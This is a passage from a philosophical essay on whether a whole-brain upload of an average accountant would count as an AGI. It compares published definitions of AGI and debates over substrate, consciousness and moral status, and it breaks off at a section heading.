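Some writers put both uploads and AIs under a broader heading instead of choosing between "human" and "AI". Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, defines a digital mind as a mind that runs on a computer and names two types. An upload is a mind that "was originally human" and now runs as software, while an AGI may follow principles from computer science and bear little or no resemblance to the human psyche. He distinguishes the two by origin, then describes practical differences that follow from it.

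One difference between uploads and AGIs is the computing power they need. An upload has to reproduce all the relevant workings of a brain, which evolved under biological constraints and may be poorly suited to computers. Sotala cites Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that running an upload in real time would most likely take between $10^{18}$ and $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second. The designers of an AGI can use any algorithm that works, and other estimates for running a mind go as low as $10^{11}$, one ten-millionth of the lowest figure for uploads.

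Uploads and designed AGIs also differ in their capacity for self-improvement. Designers can build an AGI so that it is easy to understand and modify, and it might read its own design documents. An upload would have access to its own code but might understand it no better than neuroscientists understand the brain. It could still experiment by changing copies of itself and testing the results. Motivation differs too, because an AGI might never need a capacity for boredom. The accountant's upload would get bored, and its owner would have to edit out the boredom or keep restarting a copy saved while she was fresh. Sotala adds that uploads might be no better than people at co-operating with one another.

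*The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (Muzyka, 2014) uses the word "human" only for the emulations. But for both emulations and artificial intelligences, the abstract raises the question of what would follow from granting them personhood rights. The separate names distinguish two kinds of entity without implying that the law should treat them differently.

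Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, distinguish digital minds by how closely they resemble human minds. They write that digital minds come in many varieties, some of which would differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. People might therefore owe very different duties to a digital mind that is built very differently from their own. They add that this reasoning doesn't apply to digital minds that closely resemble biological human ones, such as whole brain emulations. In one footnote, they mention "uploaded human beings". In another, they say it may be unclear whether a copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the old one. So they are confident that an upload's mind resembles a human mind but leave its identity open, which is the combination the human-mind view needs.

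A mind that comes from human brains usually resembles a human mind, but it doesn't have to. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary emulation made by averaging scans of thousands of volunteers' brains, whose thinking is at first barely coherent. Because it comes entirely from human brains but doesn't think like a person, Sotala's origin test and Shulman and Bostrom's resemblance test would probably classify it differently.

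For their survey of 67 experts, *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. They included AI systems and "other computer systems (e.g. brain simulations)", which implies that a brain simulation isn't an AI system. The experts considered brain simulations the type most likely to be capable of subjective experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to be AI systems based on machine learning. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are especially likely or important. Still, the two answers are a good reason to distinguish brain simulations from AI systems, since a survey that used "AI" for both could not have recorded them.

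Under that definition, an upload without consciousness wouldn't be a digital mind, however capable it was. The definition that Mogensen, Saad and Butlin give in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum has the same consequence. They require a conscious individual whose psychological states come from an inorganic computational substrate instead of a brain, and they don't mention where the mind came from. Replacing "AGI" with "digital mind" can therefore make an upload harder to classify, because it may require deciding whether the upload is conscious, which most definitions of AGI don't require.

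### Whether a separate class answers the question

Calling the accountant's upload a digital mind doesn't show that it isn't an AGI. Sotala's two types of digital mind, uploads and AGIs, exclude each other only if an AGI must have been designed or trained from scratch. He doesn't argue for that requirement in his paper, and the definition of intelligence he uses, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, doesn't depend on where the agent came from. If "AGI" means any artificial system with human breadth of ability, then uploads and AGIs can overlap, as taxis and electric cars do.

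Caviola and Saad's survey allows for the same overlap. Eighty-nine percent of the experts thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, but one system could still be both. Kent puts emulations in both groups. He describes human brain emulation as possibly the first form of human-level artificial intelligence, and in the same paper he supposes, for the sake of argument, that an emulation lives something like a human life of comparable value.

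The separate class is more than a new name, however, because it helps with questions that we can't answer from either of the other labels alone. The accountant's upload will need a rest after the busy season because it has a human psychology, and the company can supply ten copies in January if the employer asks because the upload is software. But both facts matter when the question is whether the upload could rewrite itself to be better at tax law. It can access its own code, which no biological accountant can do with her brain, but it may not know what to change. An AGI that someone designed to be understood might not have that problem.

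Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that if biological people could make any number of exact duplicates of themselves, societies would probably change their constitutions to stop anyone from winning elections by paying for the most copies. A special rule for uploads could therefore be reasonable even if every upload had a fully human mind, because the rule would address copying.

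## Whether one person's abilities meet the definitions of AGI

If AGI means an artificial system with roughly human breadth of ability, the accountant's upload seems to qualify. But companies and researchers have published more exact definitions, which differ in how much one person of average ability would have to be able to do to qualify. Most of these definitions don't depend on how a system came to exist or what it runs on. So if the upload runs at normal human speed, it should meet the same ones that the accountant herself would.

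### Outperforming people at their own jobs

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The accountant is autonomous enough, since she plans her own work. But she is average, so she outperforms only about half of all accountants, and she would do far worse than working nurses, translators and electricians at their jobs. Much more talented people would also fall short, because even an outstanding surgeon is unlikely to fly a plane better than airline pilots do. OpenAI's definition therefore excludes her, and probably every other person too.

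A more generous reading would compare her with people in general instead of with those who do each job. She would certainly beat a randomly chosen adult at closing the books. But neither of them could perform brain surgery, so she would not outperform the other adult at that job.

The result depends on the same ambiguity under a milder definition, which Sarma and colleagues describe as common in expert surveys. It covers any system able to do most people's jobs "at least as well as a typical human". The accountant passes if the typical human is a random member of the public, because she would be no worse at surgery than they are, but she fails if it means a typical member of the profession, which is how Sarma and colleagues take it. Their reading makes more sense, since the other would count a machine as able to do a surgeon's job even if it were as bad at surgery as most people are. They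 also list a much stricter standard, "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", which has to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses a scale instead of a single threshold. It rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of non-physical tasks they cover, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled human, or somewhat better. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. The thresholds for "Expert" and "Virtuoso" are the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper matches OpenAI's definition of AGI to the Virtuoso level.

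Above the Emerging level, the percentiles count only adults who have the skill. If the accountant speaks no Portuguese, she ranks below everyone counted. Morris and colleagues leave the list of tasks open. If it includes many specialist skills like this, she isn't a Competent AGI. If it is limited to things that nearly all adults learn to do, such as reading a letter or planning a trip, she is a borderline case, since an average person reaches the median on only about half of such tasks. She is most likely at the Emerging level, where Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT in 2023.

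They would probably not welcome that result. They say that individual humans perform unevenly but are still generally intelligent. They also say that testers can show a system isn't an AGI at a given level by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. Testers would find few such things for the accountant, so the percentile rule is stricter than their own view of people. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme for treating every system as either "narrow" or "general", and proposed five levels of generality instead. The accountant would be easier to place on a scale like that, since she can do far more than a chess program but only a fraction of what a whole workforce can.

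### Matching an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) compares the machine with one person. An AGI must match or exceed a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its abilities and how good it is at each. The paper explicitly doesn't require the combined knowledge of all educated people, and it leaves out physical abilities and specialised professional know-how. The accountant, who has a professional education and average ability, meets this definition because she is the kind of person it describes.

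Their scoring rule is harder on her. It is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues divide intelligence into ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points:

$$\text{AGI score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i, \qquad 0 \le s_i \le 10$$

The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. A total score of 100 percent counts as AGI. Sample questions include finding the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and finding the value of $k$ that makes $\int_0^\infty kxe^{-2x}\,dx$ equal 1 (the answer is 4).

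The accountant knows little chemistry and has probably forgotten her calculus. Science and calculus are worth two points each, so if she lost both, she would score 96 percent even if she got everything else right. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test, not just someone with a degree. Many well-educated adults would therefore fail a test meant to check whether someone matches a well-educated adult. One fix would be to give the test to a sample of such adults and base the pass mark on their scores.

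### A scale with no pass mark

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that didn't use people as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) calls this one of the definitions closest to a consensus among researchers. Their formal version is:

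$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which never exceeds 1. The sum runs over $E$, the set of all such environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If they are heavily biased, a good player notices after a while and changes her guess.

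$K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a game that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. An agent gets most of its score by doing well in many simple environments, so a specialist scores badly. Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because it can only play chess.

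Nobody can calculate the accountant's score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments but say it is hard to know how well a person would do in complex ones. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Even an exact score would not show whether the accountant is an AGI, because the formula ranks agents but sets no threshold for AGI.

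### Having skills and being able to learn them

The accountant does badly on several of these tests because she has spent her working life in one profession. She looks much more general when judged by what she could learn. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that a beaver can't learn to build a hive, but a human who watches bees and beavers can learn to build both hives and dams.

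*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI partly by whether they require an AI that can already do tasks or one that can learn to do them. Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues discuss, requires an AI that isn't specialised and can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. The accountant's upload easily meets this definition, since it can learn whatever she could have learned.

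Legg and Hutter give a reason to prefer measuring learning. They ask whether a young child, who adapts quickly but makes mistakes an adult would know to avoid, is as intelligent as an adult. They conclude that handling a difficult problem immediately depends on experience, while intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. By that standard, the accountant's ignorance of chemistry is weak evidence about her intelligence, although being slow to learn it would count against her.

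But being able to learn any one of many jobs is different from being able to do them all. Suppose each new profession took the accountant three years to learn. Between the ages of 40 and 65 she could learn about eight, and she would forget much of the earlier ones. Aptitude limits her too. She might become a decent nurse, but perhaps never a research mathematician, however long she studied.

A definition based on learning can also be too demanding for the accountant to meet. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. The accountant can learn, but not well enough to beat the best people in every important field.

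The table shows that her results depend mainly on whom each definition compares her with. She meets the definitions that compare her with one ordinary or educated person, but not those that compare her with the skilled people in every field. She also meets David Chalmers's definition of AI, which requires only average human intelligence.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the accountant pass? | Why |
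|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | No | She is average at her own job and untrained for most others |
| Survey definition in Sarma and colleagues | Doing most professions at least as well as a typical human | No, if that means a typical member of the profession | She has one profession |
| Top human-Expert Dominating AI | Matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | She isn't among the best at any of them |
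| Emerging AGI, Morris and colleagues | Doing about as well as an unskilled human, or somewhat better, on a wide range of tasks | Yes | She has ordinary adult abilities and can learn |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Reaching the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Probably not | She lacks most specialist skills, and is borderline on everyday ones |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, wording | Matching a well-educated adult | Yes | She is one |
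| Hendrycks and colleagues, scoring rule | Scoring 100 percent over ten abilities | Probably not | She would lose points for chemistry and calculus |
| Legg and Hutter | Collecting reward across all computable environments | No verdict | The scale has no pass mark, and nobody can compute her exact score |
| Shanahan | Learning as broad a range of tasks as a human | Yes | She learns as a human does |
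| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Learning to exceed humans at anything important | No | Her aptitude is average |

### A thousand copies

The company could try to overcome these failures by running a thousand copies of the upload. On the first day, they could close the books of a thousand businesses at once, but none would speak Portuguese or know more chemistry than she did. They would also share her misunderstandings, so they would be poor at catching one another's mistakes. If she had misread a rule about leases, every copy would misapply it. Extra output wouldn't make the group an AGI under OpenAI's definition. A firm with a thousand average bookkeepers produces more than any one person, but its staff don't outperform humans at most kinds of work.

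If the company later sent each copy to learn a different trade, the group might cover most professions after a few years, although each copy would know only accounting and one other. Whether the group then counted as an AGI would depend on whether it counted as a single system. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", so it may allow a group to qualify. But the copies would be about as good as average practitioners in most trades, and worse where the accountant had no aptitude, so they still wouldn't outperform people at most work. They would have the best chance of meeting the Competent level, which requires only median performance.

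Goldfeder and colleagues complain that people confuse two ways human intelligence might be general. One educated person can do a wide range of things, and human intelligence as a whole can specialise in almost anything. The accountant has the breadth of one educated person. A thousand retrained copies of the accountant would come closer to the breadth of a society, but only because each had specialised.

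### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Some researchers deny that even human intelligence is general, which would undermine the first premise of the short argument for calling an upload an AGI. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the dispute that followed. LeCun argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because people don't notice what they can't do. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks people are bad at because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

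Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models come close to this. He found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

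In a paper answering Hassabis, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues say it is far from obvious that brains can compute anything in principle. They add that even if brains can, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They even deny that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player of all time, is objectively good at chess, since programs that beat him easily aren't hard to write.

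LeCun and his co-authors are right that assuming unlimited time and memory makes the claim too easy to satisfy. A home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable with enough of both, and nobody thinks it was an AGI. Hassabis's reply is more convincing on learning, because people have learned to do many things that evolution never prepared them for. But that makes people general only in comparison with other animals and older machines. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already taken roughly this position. They call it debatable whether human intelligence is truly general, but have no doubt that it applies to far more things than the intelligence of non-human animals does.

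If LeCun is right, the accountant's upload isn't an AGI, but neither is any other finite system, including one that could do every job better than every human. People would then need another name for systems with human breadth of ability, and the case for applying it to the upload would be as strong as before. His objection is a better reason to stop using the term "AGI" than to deny that uploads are AGIs.

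### Comparing the upload with AI models

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues argued that AGI had already arrived. They objected that stricter tests require more than any individual human can do. The accountant's results support this objection. She fails the definitions that require matching or beating skilled people across most fields, yet people like her are the standard example of general intelligence. It would be unfair to say that a model lacks general intelligence because it can't do something no person can do.

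Even if a test is too strict, today's models might not pass a fairer one. The upload would pass a test based on one ordinary adult because it has all of that adult's abilities. A model might lack some abilities that nearly every adult has, even if it has many that no adult has.

Hendrycks and colleagues found this pattern in 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a total of 27 percent and the newer GPT-5 57 percent. GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics and all 10 for reading and writing, but 4 for visual processing and none for storing long-term memories. One of the memory tasks, which could be part of the accountant's job, is to format a balance sheet according to a new standard that came up in conversation earlier in the week. She does this easily, and so would her upload. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that such systems don't match a well-educated adult,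 because the definition requires parity across the whole range of abilities.

Those scores understate what AI can do now. By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The accountant couldn't do either. Models have also improved a great deal since January 2026, when Hassabis said that AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). LeCun has argued that current language models aren't intelligent at all, because he thinks intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training. He cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know" (The Decoder). The mathematical results are some evidence against his view, because although the models had a great deal of training in mathematics,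 nobody could have trained them on proofs that didn't exist yet.

The upload's profile would be much more even than a model's. It would see, remember, plan and follow a conversation about as well as most adults do, and it would not be superhuman at anything in the test. A model's strengths can hide its gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers often make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model a huge amount of text to work from at once, which takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on weeks of experience. They warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and still be badly impaired if it stored no new memories. That total is close to the accountant's 96 percent, even though the system, unlike her, couldn't remember the previous week.

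The upload's profile is even partly because of the choice of test, though. Psychologists worked out the ten abilities by studying people, so ordinary people have some of each. A test designed around what language models do well might include reading a thousand pages in a minute or writing in fifty languages. The accountant would score close to zero on both, and her profile would look as uneven as a language model's.

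## Whether a non-biological substrate makes the mind artificial

The accountant and her upload would get the same results on all these tests, so anyone who thinks only the upload could be an AGI has to point to a difference other than ability. The obvious one is what they run on. The short argument for calling an upload an AGI describes it as a manufactured, non-biological system. That is true of the hardware, but calling the mind that runs on it manufactured or non-biological is a further claim.

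The company supplied the machine, but the organisation of the accountant's mind came from evolution and her own life. Typing up a handwritten novel stores it as electric charges in a memory chip, but doesn't make it machine-written. The comparison is limited because the upload, unlike a novel, has to think in its new medium. If thinking or feeling requires living cells, the company never got the accountant's mind onto its servers.

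### Substrate independence

A mind's substrate is the physical material it runs on, such as neurons or silicon chips. Bostrom (2003) proposed that mental states can "supervene on any of a broad class of physical substrates". On this view, a system that carries out the right computations can be conscious, whether it is made of nerve cells or processors. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) include this thesis in a list of tentative propositions, and add that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They also think some AIs built quite differently from brains could be conscious. So even if the accountant's upload is conscious, that alone wouldn't distinguish it from a de novo AGI.

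The thesis is a form of functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but he points out that nobody knows how neurons could be either. He sees no difference in principle between the two, so he thinks people should assume by default that both can be. This reason is weak by itself, because everyone knows of at least one conscious brain, their own, while nobody has a confirmed example of conscious silicon. Chalmers therefore adds an argument based on gradual replacement, a procedure he also uses to argue that a person could survive uploading.

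### Replacing the accountant's neurons one at a time

Suppose surgeons replace one of the accountant's neurons with a silicon device that gives the same output as the neuron would for every input. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals they would have received anyway, so she behaves as she would have. The surgeons then replace a second neuron, and continue until no living neurons are left. At every stage she still says that she is conscious.

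Chalmers sees three possibilities for her consciousness: it disappears suddenly, it fades, or it stays. If it disappears suddenly, one swap must take her from full consciousness to none. But the surgeons could replace that component in ten smaller steps, and the same question arises about those steps. Either her consciousness disappears over several of them, which is fading, or replacing some minute part of a neuron ends it entirely, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.

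If her consciousness fades, at some stage she must have lost only part of it. She might see only in black and white, yet she would still describe the red figures in a ledger as red and believe that nothing had changed. She would be badly mistaken about her own experience, even though she reasoned as well as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that she most likely stays fully conscious throughout. He calls consciousness an "organizational invariant", meaning that any two systems with the same pattern of cause and effect have the same conscious states.

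He can also use the argument to answer people who say that a simulated brain can no more think than a simulated rainstorm can make anyone wet. Simulated rain isn't wet because wetness depends on water, but a simulated computer is a computer because being one depends only on organisation. If consciousness also depends only on organisation, a good enough simulation of the accountant's brain will be conscious.

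Chalmers uses the thought experiment to ask about consciousness, but it also raises the question of which swap would make the accountant an AI. If one non-biological part is enough to make a thinker artificial, as Chalmers stipulates elsewhere, she becomes an AI at the first swap, when she still has about 86 billion living neurons. Choosing the last swap seems just as arbitrary, since a single surviving cell would then keep her from being an AI.

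The word "artificial" may be vague in the way "bald" is. Men go bald, even though no single lost hair makes a man bald. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that "artificial" has no sharp boundary, and mentions cyborgs that combine natural and artificial parts. That seems right for the accountant's brain, which would be 30 percent artificial at one stage and 60 percent at another. But it doesn't follow that her mind becomes artificial by degrees. If Chalmers is right, each swap changes only the material, and her memories, reasoning and experience are the same as they would have been without it.

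If no number of swaps makes her an AI, then running on silicon isn't enough to make a mind an AI, and her upload, which has the same organisation and runs on similar chips, isn't an AI just because of its substrate. Someone could reply that the upload is different because a company copied it from a scan, but that objection is about its history, not its substrate. Or one could say that by the end the accountant is both a human mind and an AI, but then "AI" describes only what she runs on, not how she thinks.

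### Whether the swaps are possible

The philosopher Ned Block objects that the replacement argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on biological material, the accountant's experience does change as that material is replaced, and she might not notice. Schwitzgebel similarly argues that her reports are worthless as evidence, because the devices guarantee that she will say she is conscious whether or not she is. Chalmers can answer that it would still be strange for a rational person to be so wrong about herself. But that intuition comes from people with ordinary brains, and it may be a poor guide to someone whose neurons are being replaced.

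The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that anyone could make silicon substitutes for neurons. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's point that some neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon substitute would have to detect the gas in too many places to be feasible. Seth also cites evidence that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. A perfect substitute for such a neuron would apparently need a metabolism too. In his January 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he writes that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle". Schwitzgebel agrees that probably only another biological neuron could do everything a neuron does.

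These are good reasons to distrust the thought experiment, but weaker objections to an upload. A program that simulates the whole brain can also simulate the gas and the by-products, without fitting any device into living tissue. Seth doubts that simulating the gas everywhere it matters would be feasible, but that depends on computing power and on how much detail the model needs. He also thinks brains may well lack the scale separation that emulation depends on, and notes that researchers now have measures that could help test this. If brains do lack it, the company can't make the accountant's upload. If the upload works anyway, his examples remove one argument that it is conscious but don't show that it isn't.

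### Searle, Block and Seth on emulations

Some critics think that even a perfect emulation might lack a mind. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man operating a system of water pipes, with valves that correspond to the synapses in a Chinese speaker's brain. Questions in Chinese go in and sensible answers come out, but Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Chalmers replies that a system that duplicates the brain's internal computational structure, and not only its outputs, will also be conscious and understand. Searle designed the pipes to have that structure, so he and Chalmers disagree about whether the system understands Chinese.

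Searle objects to the idea that running a program is enough for a mind. According to Schwitzgebel, Searle explicitly limited his doubts to standard computer architectures and left open whether other artificial systems could be conscious. Block gives biology a larger role. He favours a theory in which consciousness arises from the way brains convert information back and forth between electrical and chemical forms, and the particular hardware is essential.

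Seth's biological naturalism holds that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He starts from the theory that brains constantly predict the causes of their sensory signals. Some of those signals come from inside the body, and the brain's predictions about them help keep the body alive. Seth thinks this is why moods and emotions feel good or bad. Even single cells stay alive by continually rebuilding themselves, so he finds no level at which a brain's program separates from its living material. The accountant's upload might simulate a heartbeat, but no living thing would depend on it to survive.

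In the 2026 essay, Seth also argues that there is "something of a contradiction" in hoping to live on as an extremely detailed brain simulation. If simple networks of neurons captured everything important, nobody would need the detail. Needing it, he argues, suggests that something besides computation matters, which a simulation won't supply. This inference is too quick, because a modeller might need the chemical detail only to work out which neurons fire and when, in which case the detail would be part of the computation.

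Seth admits that he has no decisive argument and that his is a minority view, but he still argued in an April 2026 TED talk that conscious AI is "very unlikely" (Kossowska, 2026, *Prof. Anil Seth TED Talk*). In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on the 2025 article, Johannes Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a solar-powered robot that could look for energy, replace its own faulty parts and repair its shell. It would maintain itself, though much less thoroughly than a cell does. If the company moved the accountant's upload into such a robot, the upload would have at least a crude form of the self-maintenance that Seth thinks the servers lack.

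Schwitzgebel also argues from the size of the universe. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if only Earth had conscious beings. Intelligent aliens are unlikely to share human neurobiology down to its finest details, so consciousness probably doesn't require those details. He adds that silicon chips might still be unsuitable, because life everywhere might share some feature that chips can't have.

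### The same computation on different machines

Integrated information theory gives a different reason to doubt that the upload is conscious. The theory's central quantity, $\Phi$, measures how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. $\Phi$ depends on the system's physical wiring, so two machines can do the same job and differ in $\Phi$. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reproduces an example with three small networks that all count to eight and then give a signal. The networks behave identically, but their internal causes and effects differ, and the theory implies that their consciousness differs too.

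In *Consciousness* (2014), the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch apply integrated information theory to a computer that simulates a human brain down to its synapses. They argue that the simulation wouldn't make the computer conscious, just as simulating a giant star doesn't bend the space around the machine. Because each transistor connects to only a few others, they suspect that the computer would divide into many tiny systems with very low $\Phi$, whatever program it ran. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues likewise conclude in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024) that a computer could simulate people's behaviour, and possibly even their neurons, without having their experience.

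None of this counts against silicon itself. Tononi and Koch allow that brain-like hardware that doesn't rely on software might one day come close to human consciousness. Under the same theory, *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) counts a silicon brain as conscious in the same sense as people are, provided its causal structure is very similar to a natural brain's. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues more generally that one computation can run on differently wired machines and correspond to different experiences on each. So if the company moved the accountant's upload from ordinary servers to chips wired like her brain, the upload might become conscious while still answering emails the same way, and it would lose consciousness again if the company moved it back.

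Many people will take that as a reason to reject the theory. Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses variations on gradual neuron replacement to criticise the claim that even a flawless brain simulation would lack consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a good theory should help explain why people talk about consciousness at all. When the accountant says that her tooth hurts, the pain is presumably part of why she says it. The upload would say the same thing because of the same sequence of neural events, in simulated form. If those events can produce the words without pain, it is hard to see what pain contributes in her case. A defender of the theory can reply that different mechanisms often produce the same result, but the upload's mechanism was copied from hers step by step.

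### Whether a brain map captures a psychology

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum begins with the practical problem that a connectome, the wiring diagram of a brain, leaves out serotonin, dopamine and hormones, which can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit. Even in the roundworm, these chemicals influence every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make someone sleepy, calm or excited, probably without altering the wiring. A program built from the accountant's connectome alone might therefore reproduce her memory of her clients' names but not her impatience with them.

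Mandelbaum argues that defenders of emulation must then either accept that biology is essential to consciousness or say that the important functions lie below the level of whole neurons. The second option requires copying far more detail, perhaps down to molecules, which Mandelbaum thinks would make emulation much less feasible. This is a good objection to the view that a wiring diagram is enough. But an upload that behaves as the accountant would must already include whatever chemistry affects her behaviour.

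His other argument applies even to a detailed copy. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If uploads feel nothing, they may have no desires, and on many theories a creature without desires can't have beliefs either. Mandelbaum fears that uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate. That description can't be quite right for the accountant's upload, which by assumption asks for time off in April and complains if it doesn't get it. Something in the program must cause this behavior, as her desires did. Mandelbaum could still deny that it is a desire, but his objection would then be about what the upload is rather than what it will do.

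### An AGI without a human mind

If these critics are right, the upload could meet a behavioural definition of AGI and yet not be a human mind. Seth's definitions allow for this. He defines intelligence by what a system does, and says that a sufficiently accurate simulation may count as really intelligent, just as computers really do play chess. But he holds that a simulation could be conscious only if computation is sufficient for consciousness. He could therefore accept that the upload is as intelligent as the accountant while denying that it feels anything. Anyone who thinks a human mind must be conscious would then have to say that the upload isn't one, even though it reproduces the accountant's habits and opinions.

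This makes the upload easier to classify as an AGI, since the main reason for hesitating was that it seemed to be a human mind. Gubrud's 1997 definition explicitly didn't require consciousness. A follower of Searle might argue further that real intelligence requires understanding, so the upload isn't intelligent and can't be an AGI. But that would also disqualify every de novo AGI that was a program on an ordinary computer, and would leave the upload in the same category as the best AI models.

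Even if the critics are wrong and the accountant's upload is conscious, it would still run on a machine that people made, and someone who uses "artificial" for any mind on such a machine could still call it an AGI. The debate about substrate therefore bears more on whether the upload is a human mind than on whether it is an AGI.

### Equal moral status under different labels

People resist calling an upload artificial partly because the word seems to make it matter less. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination that would prevent this. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and "differ only in the substrate of their implementation". Moral status here means counting morally for one's own sake. They defend the principle by comparing substrate with skin colour, which also has no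 fundamental moral importance.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky state that the principle doesn't imply that a computer could be conscious. Someone who agrees with Seth can accept the principle and still deny that it protects the accountant's upload, because on Seth's view the upload wouldn't have the same experience as she does. It would be more like a being that Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss separately, which has a person's reasoning and self-awareness but no feelings. They leave open whether such a being would have any moral status.

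Bostrom and Shulman mention possible exceptions even for conscious beings. On one theory, relationships can raise a being's moral status, as they may for pets and babies. The upload's status might then depend partly on whether the accountant's sister treated it as family. Bostrom and Shulman also note that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment; for example, parents can owe more to their own children than to others.

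The principle concerns how much two beings matter, not what kind of thing they are, so it doesn't settle whether an upload is an AGI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky apply it to AI systems, and hold that an AI with feelings and the higher mental capacities of a normal adult would have full moral status. If they are right, the accountant's upload could be an AGI and still matter as much as she does.

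## Whether a human origin settles the question

Someone can accept that silicon makes no difference and still deny that the upload is an AGI, because its mind came from a person. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) come close to this view in *Uploading Brain into Computer*. They ask whose brain researchers should emulate first, and describe the emulation as "not (yet) an AGI". They assume that it will start out with the original person's memories, personality and values and will inevitably become superintelligent, but they don't explain why it isn't an AGI at the start. One possible reason is that "artificial" describes how a thing came about, as "home-made" does, and the accountant's mind came about in the ordinary human way. If "artificial" instead describes what a thing is now, as "wooden" does, her forty years of life have no bearing on whether the word applies.

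### Four meanings of "artificial"

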